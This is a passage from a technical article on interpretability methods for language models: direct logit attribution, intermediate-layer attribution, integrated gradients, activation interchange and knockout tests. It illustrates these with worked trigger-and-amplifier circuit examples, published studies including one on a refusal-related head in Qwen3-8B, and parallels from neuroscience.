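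For each component, Lieberum and colleagues computed the direct contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D. This removes any contribution that only makes the model more likely to answer with a letter. Just 45 components supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. When they transferred the activity of all 45 from one question to another with a different correct letter, the model mostly gave the first question's letter, so the components that DLA selected did control the answer as a group.

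The individual scores were less reliable. Lieberum and colleagues transferred the activity of each of the 45 components separately and found that total effects matched direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers could not establish why, but suggested that later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong.

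By contrast, head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect and a very large total effect. It attends from the last token to the text of the correct answer and brings information about that answer to the last position. Later heads use this information to find the matching letter, which they copy to the output. Path patching supported this account, since of all the components tested, head 18 had the clearest and most consistent influence on where the later heads attended. Head 18 looks like a trigger for the choice of letter, but it may depend on an earlier signal, because the study did not establish how it finds the correct answer.

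Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects only for the 45 components that DLA had already selected. Head 18 had a small direct effect, but it was large enough for DLA to select it. DLA would have missed a head with an equally important indirect role and no direct effect. To find more of the circuit, the researchers had to work backwards from the heads that copy the letter. They found five other heads with strong effects on the copying heads' attention.

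The total effects varied widely from one prompt to another, and almost all of the 45 components had negative total effects when the correct answer was B, which the researchers could not explain. They recognised that a component with a high direct effect might be a false positive if later components cancel its output, but they considered the total effects too erratic to use for filtering the list. They also named some late heads "amplification" heads based on their position and attention patterns. They presented this as a hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't show that these heads meet the definition of an amplifier.

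### The case for DLA

The main advantage of DLA is that it takes little compute. One run of the model is enough to score every component, while causal patching needs an extra run for each head on each prompt. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as their direct score in the models they studied.

DLA can also find groups of components that matter. When Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B with average values, the model's score on a retrieval test fell from 0.401 to zero. Doing the same to random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Unlike plain DLA, their method takes what a head contributes from the relevant passage and subtracts what it contributes from an equal length of text elsewhere. A large direct contribution alone was a poor guide to a head's importance for retrieval, because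 some heads pushed strongly towards the right answer but drew mostly on the rest of the text, and disabling them barely affected retrieval.

DLA also helps show what a head writes once an analyst has reason to study it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit already appears in a column, one head lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column. The study also replaces the outputs of such heads with averages to check their causal role.

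For direct effects, DLA can be accurate even without the normalisation. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. They multiplied the components' outputs by the unembedding matrix to see which years each one favoured. They then used path patching to check the results for the most important neurons in one feed-forward block. This method changed only what each neuron sent directly to the logits, and it included the normalisation. The two methods gave the same pattern of favoured years and differed only in magnitude.

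In the same circuit, Hanna and colleagues measured how much of each block's influence passes through later blocks. They replaced the activity along one route at a time with activity from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and recorded how much the model's performance fell.

| Feed-forward block | Loss through the direct route | Loss through later blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
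| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The block in layer 8 has the smallest direct effect of the three and the largest indirect effect. Its direct scores don't show the greater-than pattern either, so an analyst who looked only at those scores would miss most of its part in the calculation.

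## What attribution at intermediate layers can and cannot show

Late components outrank triggers when attribution is measured at the output, so an analyst might measure it at an earlier layer instead. This makes early components easier to find, but it can't show that later components depend on them.

### Ranking components before a cutoff

The analyst chooses a cutoff layer and a direction $v$ in the residual stream, then scores each component that writes before the cutoff by how far its output points along $v$. A component that adds the vector $o_c$ scores $o_c \cdot v$, usually with the same normalisation scaling as in DLA. If the cutoff is the end of the network and $v$ is the difference between two answers' columns of the unembedding matrix, the method is the same as DLA.

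In the example circuit, T's score depends on the cutoff as follows.

| Cutoff | T adds | Total so far | T's share | T's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After T | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1st |
| After A1 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 2nd |
| After A2 | 1 | 16 | 6.25% | 3rd |

T adds 1 unit throughout. Its share falls because the total grows, and its rank falls because A1 and A2 enter the ranking above it.

This fall reflects amplification in this circuit, but the same fall can occur without it. Suppose A1 and A2 responded to the cue independently of T, adding 3 and 12 units whenever it was present. The table would be the same, although the circuit would contain three triggers and no amplifier. The two circuits differ only when something changes T. Removing T lowers the total from 16 to 0 in the original circuit but only to 15 in the second, where the behaviour still occurs. A circuit in which A1 responds to T and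 A2 responds to the cue would also produce the same table, and removing T would leave 12 units.

Comparing matched prompts doesn't filter out A1 and A2, because in all three circuits they write only when the cue is present.

### The gate that fell from second place

Frank made this mistake in the first version of *How Alignment Routes*, from April 2026. In Qwen3-8B, the layer-17 head that the paper calls the gate ranked second among the heads that write before layer 18, but it was outside the top 20 at the output. The paper explained that the head dropped out "as downstream heads amplify its signal" and compared it to a thermostat, which controls the heat without producing it.

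In the latest version, from October 2026, Frank still reports the second-place ranking but drops the explanation for it. The gate's own score stays fixed while later heads enter the ranking, so the change in rank does not show a signal moving through the layers. Frank now bases the claim that later heads depend on the gate on knockouts, in which silencing the gate lowered the direct contributions of five of six selected later heads. The first version had already reported knockouts, so removing the faulty argument did not overturn the conclusion.

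The two ranks were also measured along different directions. At layer 18, Frank used a probe direction that separates the stream on politically sensitive prompts from the stream on their matched controls. At the output, the direction separated refusal tokens from answer tokens. The gate's rank could therefore have fallen even if no later head had moved above it.

| | First version | Latest version |
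|---|---|---|
| Name of the layer-18 measure | Intermediate-layer DLA | Prefix-restricted probe-direction attribution |
| Reason for the gate's fall in rank | Later heads amplify its signal | Later heads enter the ranking |
| Support for later heads' dependence on the gate | Fall in rank and knockouts | Knockouts |
| Main measure of the effect of activation interchange | Change in DLA | Change in the probability of the text that follows the control prompt |

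The last change makes the interchange results independent of any chosen direction, at least once the analyst has decided which heads to test.

The size of the fall in rank is also hard to interpret because the number of ranked heads doubles. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, so there are 576 heads before layer 18 and another 576 in the remaining layers. A head could therefore drop hundreds of places even if no later head responds to it.

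The ranking at layer 18 is still useful for suggesting heads to test. The gate ranked near the top there, but below 150th in Frank's initial ranking at the output. But four other heads from layer 17 were also in the top 11, so an analyst could not have picked out the gate from this ranking alone.

### Choosing a direction

A probe direction captures whatever differs between two sets of prompts. In a study of refusals, this may include the detection of a topic, which is an earlier step than refusal. A component can write strongly along such a direction without affecting the answer. A trigger's output can also lie along a direction that affects the answer only after a later component converts it.

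Suppose a circuit uses one direction for detecting sensitive content and another for refusing. When the cue is present, the trigger, T, adds 1 unit along the detection direction. A converter, M, reads that unit and adds 4 units along the refusal direction. An amplifier, A, then adds 3 times the refusal signal it reads, bringing the refusal signal to 16 units. After M, a bystander, B, also responds to the cue and adds 5 units along the detection direction, but no later component reads them.

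| Component | Score along detection direction | Score along refusal direction | Loss of refusal signal from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| M | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Along the refusal direction, T scores zero at every cutoff. Along the detection direction, T ranks first at cutoffs before B writes, then second behind B, which has no effect on refusal. Neither ranking shows that the whole refusal signal depends on T.

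Real models also carry information that is hard to see along the output directions. Frank used the logit lens on Qwen3-8B, applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Refusal tokens first appeared at layer 24, on 7% of the sensitive prompts. That layer comes after both the gate in layer 17 and the proposed amplifiers in layers 22 and 23.

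*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens in GPT-2 small. At layer 6, the logit lens picked the correct next token 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. Both reached 39.0% at the last layer. Some of the tuned lens's advantage may come from learning what later layers usually add, but the gap is a reason not to treat the output directions as the only meaningful ones at earlier layers.

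Changing the definition of the output direction doesn't move the gate near the top of the ranking either. Frank ranked all 1,152 heads under four related definitions, and the gate came between 277th and 314th each time. The full rankings had correlations of at least 0.98, but the top of the list was less stable. When the definition always used "The" as the answer token instead of a token suited to the prompt, only two of the top five heads remained in the top five.

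### Query neurons and value neurons

Another way to find early components is to start from a late one that affects the answer and find what activates it. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the late neurons value neurons and the ones that activate them query neurons. They tested this method on GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, using questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months.

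A value neuron's score is the amount by which its output raises the log probability of the right answer. If $h$ is the stream before the neuron writes, $v$ is the vector it adds and $w$ is the answer token, the score is

$$\log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix at that point, as if the network ended there, so the score is another form of attribution at an intermediate layer.

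The logarithm affects which layers the highest-scoring neurons come from. A neuron that raises the answer's probability from 2% to 4% gets the same score as one that raises it from 40% to 80%. Without the logarithm, the second neuron would score 20 times as much. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, a score based on plain probability selected neurons only from layer 23 onwards, while the log score also selected some from as early as layer 17.

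Yu and Ananiadou compared scoring methods by setting the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero for each question. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% when they picked the neurons with their own score, and to 10.8% when they used a score similar to DLA. Their method did best on every measure they used, but its advantage over the DLA-like score was modest.

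The scoring rule for query neurons uses the value neuron's input weights, which form a vector $k$. The value neuron's activity depends on the dot product of $k$ with the stream. Since the stream is a sum, an earlier neuron that adds the vector $o_q$ contributes $o_q \cdot k$ to that dot product, apart from the effect of normalisation, and this contribution is the query neuron's score. For example, if $k$ is (1, 2), a neuron that adds (3, 1) scores 5, while one that adds the longer vector (4, −2) scores 0 because the value neuron doesn't respond to that direction.

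This rule is direct attribution with a later neuron's input in place of the model's output. It can find neurons that DLA misses, but it can undercount triggers for the same reason as DLA. In the example circuit, A2 reads 4 units, 3 from A1 and 1 from T. T therefore gets only 25% of the credit for activating A2, although A2 would read nothing without T. Applying the rule again to A1 would give T all the credit for A1's input, so an analyst may have to repeat the rule on earlier and earlier neurons to reach a trigger.

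Yu and Ananiadou extend the rule to attention heads by splitting each head into smaller units, whose input weights come from the head's value matrix. The score then measures an earlier neuron's effect on what the head copies, but not on where the head attends. It would therefore leave out the influence of a component like head 18 in Chinchilla, which mattered because it changed where later heads attended.

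The query neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found affect the answers. For each question, they set 1,000 high-scoring query neurons in the early and middle layers to zero, about 0.3% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B. The probability of the right answer fell by 95% in both models, while removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by only 1.1%. Random neurons are a fairly weak comparison, since many of them may be nearly inactive on a given question. The result also doesn't show that the query neurons are triggers, because a neuron that writes the same vector on every prompt can be just as necessary as one that detects the cue.

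Yu and Ananiadou multiplied the neurons' output vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that most value neurons promote words related to the answer. One in GPT-2 large promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua" and "Finland", among other countries. Only a few query neurons were readable in this way, as one would expect if they write along directions that later components convert into an answer. The important query neurons also varied more from question to question than the important value neurons. *ACE* (2025) later used the two kinds of neurons to decide where to edit a model's knowledge for facts that take several steps to recall.

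### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients credit a component for its combined influence through all later components. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a component's activity changes slightly. A single gradient can understate a component's influence, because a little more support barely changes the probability of an answer that is already 99% probable. The method therefore adds up the gradients as the component's activity rises from zero to its actual value.

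Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied this to individual feed-forward neurons. If $\bar w$ is a neuron's actual activity and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activity is $w$, the score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. When only one neuron changes, its score is the drop in probability from setting it to zero and recomputing the rest of the network, which is the neuron's total effect. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

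If the output is the total signal in the example circuit, T scores 16 and the two amplifiers score 12 each. In the circuit where all three components respond to the cue, the scores are 1, 3 and 12. Integrated gradients can therefore distinguish the two circuits, which attribution at a cutoff can't do. But the scores in the example circuit don't show that T detects the cue and the other two amplify its signal.

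### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. For each fact, they used templates from an existing dataset to make several prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ____", and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This was meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording. About four neurons per fact remained on average, which they called knowledge neurons.

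These neurons were fairly specific. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a place of birth, shared an average of only 0.09 neurons. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29% relative to its original value, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues took these results as evidence about how the model stores facts.

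Balogh argues that such neurons route information already in the stream, at least in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. Balogh had already singled out 27 of the block's 3,072 neurons as a routing circuit, based mainly on when they fire. Some fire on predictable text, and others fire when the model's predictions are uncertain.

Balogh then applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the routing circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. As Balogh acknowledges, this comparison exaggerates the overlap, because integrated gradients select influential neurons and the routing neurons are influential by definition. The stronger evidence is that eight routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, since a neuron that stored one particular fact should not score highly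 on nearly all of them.

Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. It rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell on one. Balogh attributes the increase to these neurons pushing the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", which compete with the factual answer.

Setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the probability, so the increase needs more explanation. It could come from interactions among the 20 neurons, from a ranking that included neurons with large negative scores, or from a calculation that scaled many neurons at once instead of one at a time.

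"Routing" also has a limited meaning here. No later component reads the last feed-forward block's output, so its neurons can't start a signal for others to amplify. If they push towards common words at the expense of the answer, they are inhibitors of the answer and possibly carriers of the common words. Balogh describes the routing circuit as diagnostic rather than causal. Setting the circuit's main indicator neuron to zero changed the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%.

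The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and it doesn't refute the BERT results. Balogh skipped the comparison of several prompts for the same fact, but that step would probably not have removed neurons that score highly on almost every prompt. The near-absence of shared neurons in BERT therefore more likely reflects a difference between the models or the layers studied. BERT uses the words on both sides of a blank, while GPT-2 uses only the words that come before. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

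## Swapping activations to test necessity and sufficiency

Activation interchange tests what the model would have done if one component had a different activation, which attribution can't show. It replaces the component's activation with the one from the matched prompt, then recomputes everything after it.

### The two directions

An analyst needs a pair of matched prompts, one with the cue and one without, and a measure $Y$ of the behaviour, such as a logit difference. The procedure for a component $h$ has three steps:

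1. Run the model on both prompts. Record the scores $Y_{\text{cue}}$ and $Y_{\text{none}}$, and save the activity of $h$ from each run.
2. Run the cue prompt again with $h$ set to its no-cue activity, and record the new score, $Y_{\text{out}}$.
3. Run the no-cue prompt again with $h$ set to its cue activity, and record the new score, $Y_{\text{in}}$.

The second step measures necessity and the third measures sufficiency, each as a share of the original gap between the prompts:

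$$N_h = \frac{Y_{\text{cue}} - Y_{\text{out}}}{Y_{\text{cue}} - Y_{\text{none}}}, \qquad S_h = \frac{Y_{\text{in}} - Y_{\text{none}}}{Y_{\text{cue}} - Y_{\text{none}}}$$

For example, let $Y$ be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and suppose it is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, a gap of 8. If replacing a head's activity on the Colosseum prompt with its activity on the Louvre prompt lowers $Y$ from 4 to 2, the head's necessity is 2/8, or 25%. If the reverse swap raises $Y$ from −4 to −3.2, its sufficiency is 0.8/8, or 10%. A component that works against the behaviour can have negative scores, and a swap that pushes $Y$ past its value on the other prompt gives a score above 100%.

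Heimersheim and Nanda call the second step noising and the third denoising, because researchers often treat the no-cue prompt as a corrupted version of the prompt with the cue. They stress that the two steps are not symmetric, so the result of one can't be inferred from the result of the other.

To score a swap, Frank has the model write a short reply to the harmless prompt in each pair, then measures how improbable that reply is after each prompt, averaged over its tokens. The score is how far swapping one head's activity closes or opens the gap between the two measurements. The swap covers every token position that the two prompts share, but none in the reply. Single heads account for little of the gap, and even the gate in Qwen3-8B scores only about 1% for necessity.

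### The proposed rule

Frank treats a head with positive necessity and sufficiency as a candidate trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier. The reasoning is that a trigger's activity can start the signal on a prompt without the cue, but an amplifier would have no signal to strengthen there.

In the example circuit, however, all three components pass both tests.

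| Component | Total in cue run after swap | Necessity | Total in no-cue run after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| A1 | 4 | 75% | 12 | 75% |
| A2 | 4 | 75% | 12 | 75% |

To test whether A1 is sufficient, the analyst runs the no-cue prompt and sets A1's output to the 3 units it adds when the cue is present. T still adds nothing, but A2 reads 3 units and adds 9, so the total is 12. That exceeds the threshold of 10, so the behaviour occurs. Injecting A2's 12 units also produces the behaviour. An analyst who recorded only whether the behaviour occurred would score all three components 100% on both tests.

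The rule fails here because the swap transfers an amplifier's output, which already contains the amplified signal. A2's 12 units exist only because T and A1 were active in the run that supplied them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out more generally that a component's saved activity reflects everything that came before it, so restoring a late component can restore the behaviour without restoring the earlier ones. They also note that ordinary swapping can't distinguish a component that only passes a signal on from one that boosts a signal that also reaches the output by another route.

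Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what separates the two scores. Before division by the gap, necessity minus sufficiency is

$$Y_{\text{cue}} - Y_{\text{out}} - Y_{\text{in}} + Y_{\text{none}}$$

This is an interaction effect, which measures how much more the component's activity matters when the rest of the model has also processed the cue. If the component's effect and the effect of everything that bypasses it are additive, the interaction is zero and the two scores are equal. Every step in the example circuit is linear, so necessity equals sufficiency for the trigger and for both amplifiers. Frank's rule actually tests for interaction, which triggers and amplifiers can each have or lack.

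The sizes of the scores do not reliably identify triggers either. Frank ranks heads in Qwen3-8B by the product of the two scores. In the example, this would put T first, with 1.00 against 0.56 for each amplifier. But if two triggers each supplied half a unit in place of T, each would score 50% on both tests, giving a product of 0.25, and both amplifiers would rank above them.

Some components that control amplification score zero. Suppose a component G adds the same vector on every prompt, and A2 amplifies only when that vector is present. G's activity is identical in the two runs, so swapping it changes nothing and both its scores are zero. But setting G's output to zero stops A2 from amplifying, and the total falls from 16 to 4.

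### When the rule holds and when it reverses

An amplifier does show necessity without sufficiency if its output has an effect only in combination with another signal that the cue produces. Suppose the example circuit ends with a component D, which passes the total to the output only if the stream also contains a marker vector. If T writes both the marker and its 1 unit, injecting T into the no-cue run starts the amplifiers and lets D pass the total. Injecting A2 produces 12 units, but D blocks them because the marker is absent. In this circuit, the rule classifies every component correctly.

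If another component, U, writes the marker when it detects the cue, the rule misclassifies the trigger. Injecting T then produces the full 16 units, but D blocks them too.

| Component | Necessity | Sufficiency if T writes the marker | Sufficiency if U writes the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A1 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| A2 | 75% | 0% | 0% |

U also scores 100% for necessity and 0% for sufficiency, so in this version of the circuit all of these components look like amplifiers, even though two of them respond directly to the cue.

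The same pattern appears in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the necessity and sufficiency of all 144 attention heads on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts. The second prompt in each pair replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, so no name occurred twice. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 for necessity, but their sufficiency was close to zero. The proposed rule would classify them as amplifiers, although they carry out the first step of the circuit. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name near the end of the circuit, had the highest sufficiency of any head (2.575 in units of logit difference) but a necessity of only 0.294.

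The choice of prompts explains much of this. If a prompt contains neither name, the later heads have no "Mary" to copy, however well the detecting heads steer them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used pairs in which the same two names traded places, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings was 0.919, compared with 0.509 for the pairs with unrelated names. For prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, it was 0.996. A head's apparent role can therefore change with the choice of matched prompt.

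Using more similar prompts can hide parts of the circuit, though. When the two names trade places, a ranking by necessity would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, including one that ranked second with unrelated names. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so much of the activity that detects the repetition is the same in each, and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

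### AND, OR and additive arrangements

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits by how a component combines its inputs. The component needs all of its inputs in an AND arrangement, but any one is enough in an OR arrangement. In an additive arrangement, called an ADDER, each input contributes part of the total.

For two inputs of equal size, swapping one at a time gives these scores.

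| Arrangement | Necessity of each input | Sufficiency of each input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 100% | 0% |
| OR | 0% | 100% |
| Additive | 50% | 50% |

A search that tests only for necessity misses OR inputs, and one that tests only for sufficiency misses AND inputs. Most automated methods for finding circuits test for necessity. Chen and colleagues run both searches and classify a connection as an AND input if only the necessity search finds it, as an OR input if only the sufficiency search finds it, and as additive if both do. The two searches need equally strict cutoffs, because a small additive contribution can pass one, narrowly fail the other, and be misclassified.

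Frank takes necessity without sufficiency as the sign of an amplifier, while Chen and colleagues take it as the sign of one input to an AND arrangement. Chen and colleagues' reading stays closer to the measurement, since it describes how a component's output combines with others and leaves open what made the component respond. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" network, for example, the head that copies "Nobel" doesn't amplify anything, but it is still necessary without being sufficient, because the neuron it feeds also needs "Peace".

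In the language models they studied, Chen and colleagues found that OR arrangements typically link routes that perform the same function, while AND arrangements often join routes that perform different functions. Redundant routes make search results unstable, because a method that removes connections one at a time can discard either of two equivalent routes and then has to keep the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models. The circuits differed in structure between runs and between common and rare words, yet connections from one generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A trigger's absence from one published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

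### Backup triggers and self-repair

A backup can hide a trigger from the necessity test. Suppose the example circuit has a second trigger, T′, which adds 1 unit when the cue is present but T's output is missing. On the ordinary cue run, T adds 1, T′ adds nothing and the total is 16. When the analyst gives T its no-cue activity, T′ adds the missing unit, the amplifiers work as before and the total is still 16. The backup therefore reduces T's necessity score from 100% to zero, while its sufficiency score remains 100%. T′ is inactive in both original runs, so it scores zero on both tests. The analyst has to remove both triggers together to see that the behaviour depends on them.

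Wang and colleagues found backups of this general kind in GPT-2 small. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, other heads took over part of the work. McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another could compensate, and they named this the Hydra effect. The effect surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70%, which leaves 30% of the original component's effect visible.

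The compensation can be larger. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing these heads together with the eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues use this kind of interaction to find backups. They measure how much damage removing each head does, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on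 which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted. The method would find T′ in the example, but only after the analyst had identified T as the component to remove.

Some heads labeled "backup" do not behave like T′. Wang and colleagues had noted that four of the eight resemble the main copying heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so these three appear to work alongside the main heads all the time. Others became more important when the main heads were absent. One head's necessity rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in logit difference, and another changed from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

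Removing a component can look harmless for several reasons. One is the final normalisation: if the removal shortens the residual stream vector, normalisation enlarges the other components' contributions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. The figure is only a rough guide, because the raw percentages were often extreme and Rushing and Nanda clipped each one to between 0% and 100%.

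Another mechanism can produce apparent repair without any component switching on. If a later component always cancels most of what an earlier one writes, removing the earlier one also removes the cancellation. The later component follows the same rule throughout, but it appears to have repaired most of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair occurs because later components respond in proportion to a signal's strength. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's ability to separate the two. The researchers moved those neurons' activity in steps from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured what later components contributed at each step. The contributions changed along approximately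 straight lines, whereas those of a backup that activates only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the contributions at the steps in between fairly well. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable response.

These results show that steady opposition is common, at least for this task and among components whose output weights favour or suppress truth-related words. They don't rule out true backups. In GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit, three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test did not follow the straight-line pattern.

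### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Knockout and interchange are different tests because they remove different things. For example, a component might add 8 units on the cue prompt, 6 on the matched prompt and 5 on average across a large set of texts. If nothing later responds to it, replacing its output on the cue prompt has these effects:

| Replacement | New output | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
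| Zero | 0 | −8 |
| Average | 5 | −3 |
| Matched prompt | 6 | −2 |

Zeroing a component's output removes everything the component does, including effects unrelated to the cue. It can also give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use, since the component's output may never be close to zero. Replacing the output with its average keeps what the component usually adds. Swapping removes only what differs between the two prompts, which makes it the best of the three for studying a cue, but for the same reason it can't detect the gain component G.

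Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that neither the swapping effect nor the zeroing effect limits the size of the other. In one of his constructions, the model makes one decision if a score is positive and another if it is negative. The score on the no-cue prompt is −1, and each of several components contributes −0.5 there and 1 on the cue prompt. Swapping in any one component's cue activity raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and reverses the decision. Zeroing any one component raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, which does not change the decision. This can look like self-repair even though no component has responded to the change. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), the two effects also differed in a pretrained model, by between 0.224 and 0.852 in all five cases, where 1 is complete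 recovery of the original output.

Ahmad and colleagues describe all three replacements as different doses of one intervention. In the table, zeroing changes the component's output four times as much as swapping does. If the component added 7.9 units on the matched prompt instead of 6, zeroing would change it 80 times as much. The dose therefore varies between prompt pairs without the researcher choosing it. Ahmad and colleagues moved activity towards its value on the opposite statement, which need not shorten the stream vector as zeroing often does. This may partly explain why they traced at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation.

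Swapping can also do more damage than zeroing, because wrong information can disrupt later components more than missing information does. Guo, Du and Chen (*Beyond Importance*, 2026) compared the two on factual prompts in GPT-2 small. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", they replaced the first feed-forward block's output at the last position with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th. Across 500 prompt pairs, swapping this block's output had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it, on a scale based on squared changes in the score. Direct logit attribution, zeroing and a gradient-based method ranked the block between 9th and 13th of the model's 24 attention and feed-forward blocks, while Guo and colleagues' measure ranked it first.

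Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common. The swap mattered much less when both prompts asked for the same kind of fact, such as a person's citizenship, but only a little less when both concerned the same subject. The early block therefore seems to carry information about the kind of fact requested. Holding the late layers at their original outputs during the swap removed 82% of the mean squared change in the score, so the block acts mainly through later components, as a trigger would. However, these swaps are less controlled than a swap between matched prompts, because they paired prompts by the model's score and the general size of the layers' direct contributions, so the wording and subject could differ completely.

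### Command, trigger and gating neurons in animals

Neuroscientists developed a similar pair of tests for nerve cells. In the 1960s, Wiersma and Ikeda described "command" neurons in crayfish. Stimulating one made the swimmerets, the small paddles under the abdomen, beat in rhythm. Researchers later used the term for many kinds of neuron, and Kupfermann and Weiss proposed a strict criterion in *The Command Neuron Concept* (1978). An experimenter first records how the neuron fires while a stimulus produces the behaviour. Silencing or removing the neuron must prevent the stimulus from producing the behaviour, and making the neuron fire in the recorded pattern must produce the complete behaviour without the stimulus.

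The sufficiency test closely matches activation interchange, because it restores the neuron's natural activity instead of applying an arbitrary amount of stimulation. The necessity test is closer to zeroing, since silencing a neuron removes all its activity.

Redundancy has also complicated necessity tests in animals. Fish have a pair of giant Mauthner cells in the brainstem, and when one fires, it starts a rapid escape turn. But when Eaton and colleagues destroyed these cells in goldfish in the early 1980s, the fish could still make fast escape turns using other neurons. The Mauthner cells therefore fail the necessity test under the strict criterion, even though they normally start the response.

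In *"Necessary and Sufficient" in Biology Is Not Necessarily Necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) point out that in logic the phrase means that two things always occur together. Silencing a neuron and then stimulating it shows only that the behaviour failed without the neuron and followed its activation under the conditions tested. They suggest calling such a neuron "indispensable" and "inducing" instead. Gomez-Marin (2017) argued that the behaviour may remain unexplained even when a neuron passes both tests, because the tests don't show how the neuron's activity leads to it. Both criticisms apply to interchange scores, which also depend on the chosen prompts and don't describe the steps between a component and the output.

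The leech offers the closest parallel to triggers and amplifiers. In the 1980s, Brodfuehrer and Friesen identified trigger neurons in its head whose brief activity starts a bout of swimming that continues long after they stop firing. Gating neurons, further along the nerve cord, fire throughout the swim. In 1978, Weeks and Kristan had shown that stimulating a single gating neuron, cell 204, could start swimming and keep it going. So a gating neuron, like A1 and A2 in the example circuit, can pass the sufficiency test even though it normally acts after the trigger. Researchers told the two types apart by comparing when they fired. They also stimulated a trigger neuron while recording from a gating neuron, and found that the trigger neuron excites the gating neuron.

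## Testing whether one component depends on another

The leech researchers stimulated one neuron while recording from another. The equivalent test in a transformer is to remove the suspected trigger, recompute the rest of the network and measure what each later component writes. Frank calls this a knockout cascade. It measures the link between two components, whereas interchange scores measure only the effect on the model's output.

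### Knockout cascades

In the example circuit, removing one component at a time gives these results.

| Removed | T adds | A1 adds | A2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
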